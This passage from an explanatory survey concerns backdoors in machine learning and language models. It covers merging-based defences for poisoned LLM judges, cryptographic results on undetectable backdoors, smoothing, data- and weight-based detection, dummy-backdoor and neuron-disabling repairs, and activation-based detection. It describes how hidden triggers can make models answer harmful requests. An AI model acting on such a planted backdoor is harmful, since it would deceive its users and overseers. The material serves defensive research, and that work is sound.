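Developers already merge single-score and pairwise judges to get one model that can do both, so the defence costs almost nothing extra.

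| Judge's task | Access | ASR before merging | ASR after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | minimal | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Single scores | partial | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Single scores | full | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Pairwise | minimal | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| Pairwise | partial | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Pairwise | full | 95.0% | 58.8% |

For single scores under full access, the ASR fell from 93.8% to 0%, and the average score fell from 4.9 to 1.62, close to the clean judge's 1.51. The average is worth checking as well as the ASR. Further fine-tuning on clean data, one of the alternatives tested, reduced the ASR to 6.25% but left the average at 2.79, so the adversary's answers still scored more than a point too high.

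Merging was much less effective for pairwise choices. Under full access, the ASR after merging was still 58.8%, far above the clean judge's 22.5%, and under minimal access the ASR rose. The abstract's statement that merging reduces the ASR "to near 0%" therefore holds only for single scores.

Tong and colleagues attribute the effect to dilution, meaning that a backdoor weakens when the weights that carry it count for only half of the merged model. This reasoning is clear when the other model is clean, but here both models had backdoors, and dilution doesn't predict that one task would recover completely and the other wouldn't. Merging two judges trained for the same task would have helped separate the effect of averaging from that of mixing tasks.

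Abad, Krček and colleagues advise researchers to test every defence on a model with no backdoor, to measure how much the defence itself harms performance. The *BadJudge* tables don't include this control, which for merging would be a merger of two clean judges. After merging, the pairwise judge under full access agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 56.2% of clean comparisons, compared with 78.75% for a clean judge. Without the control, readers can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the poisoning and how much from the merging.

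## Whether the victim can discover the backdoor

The three-stage definition has a victim who doesn't know about the backdoor, but it leaves open whether a victim who looked could find it. The answer depends on who trained the model, and on whether the victim has the training data, the finished model, or only the inputs the model receives in use.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) define undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but this check won't reveal whether the company has kept a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

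### A definition with a secret key

In this definition, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms. The first, *Backdoor*, is a training algorithm that returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key, bk. The second, *Activate*, takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′. With the two labels written as +1 and −1, the requirement is

$$x' = \text{Activate}(x;\, bk), \qquad \|x - x'\| \leq \gamma, \qquad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

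for every x in a specified set. The bound γ (gamma) limits how far x′ can be from x by some measure of distance, such as the number of features that differ. The minus sign means that the label flips.

The three-stage definition has no counterpart to γ, so its trigger can be any size. It usually adds the same trigger t to every input, whereas *Activate* can use the key to compute a different change for each one. It measures success as a rate, while Goldwasser and colleagues require the flip to work on every input in the set.

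The largest difference is who trains the model. The adversary runs *Backdoor*, which replaces both generation and insertion and need not involve any poisoned data. The adversary is therefore the dishonest contractor of *BadNets* rather than the spammer who adds 100 emails to a company's training data.

Under this definition, *Activate* changes an input so that the model's label flips, whether the original label was right or wrong. If the spam filter wrongly passes a spam email, *Activate* turns it into one the filter blocks, which does not help a spammer. A second version of the definition, for models that output any number between −1 and 1, avoids this by letting the adversary choose which end of the range the output should be near.

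### What "undetectable" means

Undetectability is a comparison with an honest training algorithm, *Train*. Suppose a detector receives a classifier that came from either *Train* or *Backdoor* and has to decide which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector A that runs in a reasonable time,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \;\leq\; n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here A is the detector, which outputs 1 to flag a classifier as backdoored, and h is the honest classifier. Detection gets harder as the security parameter n grows. The right-hand side is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. "Reasonable time" means polynomial time, so the detector's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The detector therefore flags honest and backdoored models almost equally often.

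The strength of this guarantee depends on what the detector can access. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if a detector that can only submit inputs and read the outputs fails to detect it. It is *white-box undetectable* if the detector fails even with the complete model, including every weight. These terms describe the detector's access here, although elsewhere in this literature they usually describe the adversary's knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker kind of undetectability for a detector that has access only to averages, such as the error rate, which is all that the acceptance test in *BadNets* uses.

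Undetectability already implies normal behaviour on clean inputs, so no separate condition is needed. Measuring accuracy is a quick test, and it would expose a model that did noticeably worse than an honestly trained one. For the same reason, inputs that activate the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

A separate property, *non-replicability*, concerns people who see the backdoor in use. A backdoor is non-replicable if someone who has the model and can request altered versions of as many inputs as they like is barely better at producing a new activating input than someone who has only the model. The definition is comparative because the model may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone might find. The spam filter's backdoor is replicable, since a recipient who notices the odd phrase can paste it into another email. A stranger who sees Chen and colleagues' trigger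 can also copy it, even though they wanted their secret key to keep strangers out.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main theorems, and *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the second. Each theorem shows that a backdoor with the stated properties exists.

| Theorem | Honest training it imitates | What the detector sees | Non-replicable? | Assumption |
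|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | any procedure | outputs for inputs of its choice | yes | secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | random Fourier features | the whole model and the training data | no | certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | any procedure, followed by obfuscation | the whole model | yes | indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |

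A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key, and only that holder can produce a valid one. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, so the black-box theorem is about as well founded as a result of this kind can be. But a bank that inspects the weights may still be able to tell that the model has a backdoor, even though it can't find an input that activates it.

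The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models, those trained with random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a small network consists of random numbers and training sets only the last layer. The adversary runs the standard algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the supply of random numbers. The theorem also requires that the classifier never be too close to undecided on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, using a different assumption.

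A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The white-box theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm, even for approximate answers. The first problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points, and the second is to find short steps between points in independent directions, one for each dimension.

Both problems concern arbitrary lattices, so the assumption would survive a fast quantum algorithm that worked only on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. Advances in lattice algorithms threaten the black-box theorem less, because it requires only that some secure signature scheme exist, whether or not that scheme uses lattices.

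The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues covers any training procedure, but only if the honest developer also obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A precise version, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated forms of two programs that have the same size and behave identically. A company might obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data. The theorem gives no guarantee if the victim expects an ordinary, unobfuscated network, and the researchers call their constructions purely theoretical. They also extend the idea to language models, under a further assumption about hiding messages in text.

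### What the theorems leave open for poisoned data

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true in the sense that no efficient test can catch every backdoor a dishonest trainer might plant. It doesn't imply that backdoors made by ordinary poisoning are hard to find.

The company with the spam filter trains the model itself. The spammer never runs *Backdoor* and doesn't control the weights or the random numbers, so none of the three theorems applies. Goldwasser and colleagues say that a *Backdoor* algorithm could in principle work by poisoning data, but that, given existing defences, it would probably not be white-box undetectable. Those defences look for statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a model's internal features.

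Developers of large networks also normally train every layer, whereas the models in the white-box theorem keep a random first layer. Whether a similar theorem holds for fully trained networks is an open question, and Goldwasser and colleagues present theirs as a proof of concept.

For outsourced training, Hong and colleagues suggested that the trainer supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed computation. The white-box theorem shows that this proof isn't enough if the trainer also picks the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply them, or that several servers generate them jointly, in which case one honest server is enough. Both options work when the client knows exactly which computation it wants, but they help much less when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise.

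### Smoothing the output

A victim who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, in which the victim adds random noise to each input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy, and averages the outputs. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ (sigma) in each feature, the smoothed model h̄ satisfies

$$|\bar{h}(x)-\bar{h}(x')| \;\leq\; \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|$$

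for models whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Two inputs that are close together have nearly the same neighbourhood of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much. The bound holds for any model, however maliciously someone built it.

The constant e√2 is about 3.84, so if *Activate* changes an input by at most a tenth of σ, the smoothed output moves by at most 0.38. An email with a score of 0.5, where positive means spam, would still be classified as spam. An email with a score of 0.2 might not be, so smoothing protects only inputs whose smoothed scores are far enough from zero.

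Averaging also blurs distinctions that the model should make. Goldwasser and colleagues bound the added error by 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of features and L measures how fast the correct answer can change as the input changes. This bound assumes that the correct answer varies smoothly and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. A company that doubts these assumptions can measure the smoothed model's accuracy instead. Averaging takes more computation too. About 740 noisy copies of an input are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, by the inequality that Goldwasser and colleagues use.

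The main limit of smoothing is that the victim must choose σ without knowing γ. A small σ gives no useful guarantee against a backdoor that makes large changes, and a σ large enough to give one can make the model useless on clean inputs. Smoothing works better against the small, bounded changes in this definition than against a trigger such as a Post-it note on a stop sign, which changes many pixels greatly.

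### When the victim has the training data

A company that trains its own filter can search the training data for the poisoned emails, but it does not know what to look for because nothing in the data shows which feature the adversary chose.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. To demonstrate this, the researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and kept the "cat" labels. A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. But a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, and a dataset might contain a hundred such images by chance.

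The paper also gives examples of backdoor-like behavior that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that adding antlers makes a classifier more likely to label an image "deer". The tennis ball example is debatable, because the altered image does contain one. These examples support, but do not prove, the conclusion that every method of searching the data for a backdoor needs some assumption.

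*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* sorts existing defences into four groups by what they assume. The first group assumes that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in a model's internal features. The second assumes something about the trigger, such as that it is small. The third assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. The fourth assumes that every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the adversary can poison. Defences in this last group can guarantee that no attack below a certain size will work, but real datasets contain many useful features that appear only a few times, so achieving this guarantee lowers accuracy.

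The paper's own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with some feature when its training data contain exactly k other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Performance here means agreement with the labels in the dataset. For the spam filter, adding one more poisoned email makes the filter noticeably more likely to classify other emails with t as "legitimate", which matches their labels, whereas adding one more email with a common word such as "meeting" changes almost nothing. As an illustration, the researchers put a small red square in 1% of a set of images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the set. Their practical algorithm uses an approximation that requires less compute, and it removes the examples that contain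 the strongest feature. It worked against a range of standard attacks.

The argument for this assumption is that a natural feature stronger than t would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to remove t rather than that feature. But every dataset, even a clean one, has a strongest feature, so the assumption helps a company locate poisoned examples if there are any, but doesn't by itself show that there are.

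In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), the defender also has the poisoned dataset but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, what the trigger is, or which label is the target. The defence relies on the observation that a model's confidence changes unusually fast on poisoned examples early in training. The defender trains a classifier, takes the 5% of examples whose confidence varied most, and treats their most common label as the target.

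The defender then asks a large language model to guess the trigger. It looks for patterns in the examples with the target label and rewrites other texts to include them. The classifier's response shows whether each guess was good. In one run, the language model recovered the trigger after three rounds. Finally, the defender adds the suspected trigger to the whole dataset without changing any labels and retrains the classifier, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target label.

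The researchers tested this on three text datasets with four kinds of trigger. On average, the repair reduced the attack success rate from 93.29% to 14.29% and accuracy on clean text from 91.86% to 88.62%. (The abstract gives the reduction in the success rate as 76.2%, but these averages differ by 79 percentage points.) Clean accuracy fell much further in one case, from 90.55% to 70.26%, for film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger.

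The main tests used a poisoning rate of 20%, and others used rates from 10% to 40%, so poisoned examples were a large part of what the defender examined. The results don't show how well the method would find 100 poisoned emails among 10,100.

### When the victim has only the model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) assume a defender who has only the weights of an image classifier's final layer and no images.

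The final layer has one set of weights and one constant, called a bias, for each class. It uses these to compute each class's score from the image's internal features, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training on images with the trigger repeatedly pushes up the target class's score, which tends to leave unusual values in that class's weights or bias. In some networks the target class has a higher average weight, while in others it has a larger bias or an unusual distribution of weights. The detector therefore combines several indicators and compares the result with a profile of clean models.

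Yu and colleagues tested the detector, which needs no data, on more than 5,000 backdoored classifiers covering 12 network designs and 20 kinds of trigger. Some of the backdoors came from poisoned data, others from manipulated training or direct changes to the weights. The detector caught 97.17% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones. It took about a millisecond per model. Earlier methods that also needed no data caught less than 65% of the backdoored models.

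An alarm's usefulness depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a website hosts 100,000 image classifiers and 100 of them have backdoors. At these rates, the detector would flag about 97 of the backdoored models and about 950 clean ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be right. The alarms would still help in choosing which models to examine more closely. The results are also consistent with the white-box theorem, which shows that some backdoors escape every efficient test but doesn't rule out a test that catches thousands of others.

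Language models produce open-ended text, so they have no short list of classes to compare. Several recent defences skip detection and try to remove any backdoor that may be there. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* assumes that the defender knows the backdoor's purpose, such as making the model answer harmful requests, but not its trigger. Like Huang and colleagues' defender, this defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it with further training.

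The method depends on the two backdoors working in similar ways inside the model. The researchers measured how each trigger shifts the model's internal activity and scored how similar the directions of these shifts were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated. In the middle and later layers, pairs of triggers of the same kind scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Pairs of different kinds, such as an invented word and a writing style, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

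This table gives the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the defender received a finished model. Success means that the model didn't refuse a harmful request containing the unknown trigger.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary training on refusals | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% |
| writing style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% |
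| sentence structure | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% |

The third column shows ordinary training on refusals, which serves as a control. The last step of the defence also trains the model to refuse, so general caution could explain part of the improvement. But ordinary refusal training helped much less, which suggests that planting and removing the dummy also contributes. Helpfulness scores barely changed for Llama but fell for Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 4.63 to 4.04 out of 10 in the random-string test. Each success rate comes from 99 requests, so 1.01% is a single request.

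The defender's knowledge of the backdoor's purpose matters. When the researchers planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. They suggest planting several dummies for different purposes, which requires more resources. A company with no idea what an adversary might want would have to guess which purposes to cover.

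Li, Han and colleagues disable neurons instead. Their method searches for words that make the model's internal activity on a harmful request resemble its activity on a harmless one, then disables the neurons most involved in this effect. On six open language models, disabling 0.1% of the neurons cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, so a rate of 80% would fall below 4%. The models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance on average. The defender needs neither the trigger nor the training data, but must also guess the backdoor's purpose, because the search starts from harmful requests.

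As with model merging, a defender can use these methods without learning whether there was a backdoor. A low attack success rate afterwards is also hard to interpret if only the original trigger was tested, because Abad and colleagues found that alternative triggers often still worked on repaired image classifiers.

### When the victim can inspect live inputs

A company can also check each input as it arrives. The question is then whether *this* email activates a backdoor, which may have an answer even when no test of the model alone would work. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study it as a game between an attacker and a defender:

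1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, 𝒟, and an honest classifier f from a given class of functions.
2. A random draw from 𝒟 determines the trigger, x\*, which is a single input.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f\* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x\*, meaning a different one from f, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

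The attacker knows the defender's method. The defender sees the full description of the classifier and can draw more inputs from 𝒟, but has no honestly trained copy to compare it with.

The defender has a chance because the trigger x\* is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f. Suppose instead that the attacker could choose f after seeing x\*, and that every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. The attacker could pick the f that outputs 1 on x\*, and an f\* that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, and could only guess which function it was.

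With unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where VC is the VC dimension of the class, the measure of flexibility that also appears in Manoj and Blum's bound. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million, the defender fails with a probability of around 0.001. If it changes one input in a thousand, the formula may promise nothing better than guessing.

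Rarer backdoors are easier to catch because of how the defender tests an input. The defender draws a small sample of ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect classifier itself, and uses them to predict the label of the input under test. If the backdoor affects few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, so the prediction reflects the classifier without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the classifier's output, the input is suspicious.

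Christiano and colleagues show that the result changes when the defender has limited computing power, as real defenders do. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples also has an efficient defence. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Polynomial-size decision trees do have one when all inputs are equally likely, and it takes no longer than running one tree once.

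The game differs from the spam example because the spammer chooses t and can add it to many emails, whereas the attacker in the game must accept a random trigger that is a single input. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the company can catch spam containing t. Christiano and colleagues also describe later work by Goldwasser and colleagues in which the defender doesn't need to flag anything and only has to produce a label that is accurate on average. That work gives efficient methods for functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial.

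Mahmoud and colleagues tested live detection in language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared a clean model with a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts to find which features the backdoor had changed. Several of these recurred across backdoors with different triggers and purposes. In one model, suppressing a single shared feature caused a 96% drop in the success of a backdoor that makes the model misjudge a text's sentiment, so at least some of the features help cause the behaviour.

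The same features can help a developer who is still training the model. When Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed them during fine-tuning, a backdoor for harmful requests in an 8-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 3.03% instead of 95.00%. The method did little in some other cases. In a 4-billion-parameter model, it only reduced the success rate of a backdoor that gives harmful advice to users in a particular country from 32.32% to 29.20%.

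For detection, the defender makes its own backdoored model, picks the ten features that changed most, and trains a small classifier to separate triggered prompts from clean ones. Mahmoud and colleagues trained this detector on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

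Across six models, the detector scored between 0.60 and 0.81. Even at the top of that range, it rates a clean prompt as more suspicious than a triggered one about one time in five. These scores are clear evidence that different backdoors have something in common, but the detector would raise far too many false alarms for a company screening millions of emails to find a few with a trigger.
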